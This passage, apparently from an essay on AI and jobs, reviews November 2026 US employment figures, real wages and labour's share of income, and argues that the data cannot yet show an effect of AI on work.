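American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, far from Amodei's prediction. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Health care added 17,000 jobs, and the building of AI infrastructure helped manufacturing add 13,000. Transport and warehousing lost 13,000, but one month's figure is not evidence about the effect of driverless trucks. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so real hourly wages fell slightly.

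The economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and firms cannot find more people. But the numbers would look the same if discouraged workers had stopped looking for jobs, because the unemployment rate doesn't count them. The labour force shrank by 1 million over the year, though retirement and lower immigration can cause that too.

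Workers' share of income cannot settle the question either. It is usually estimated at about 60 per cent of the value produced in rich countries, or two-thirds of American national income, depending on the measure. The Economic Policy Institute finds that income has shifted from pay to profits since 1979. A further fall would continue a trend that began more than forty years before ChatGPT, so to attribute it to AI, economists would need to show that it had sped up in the firms and occupations that use AI most.
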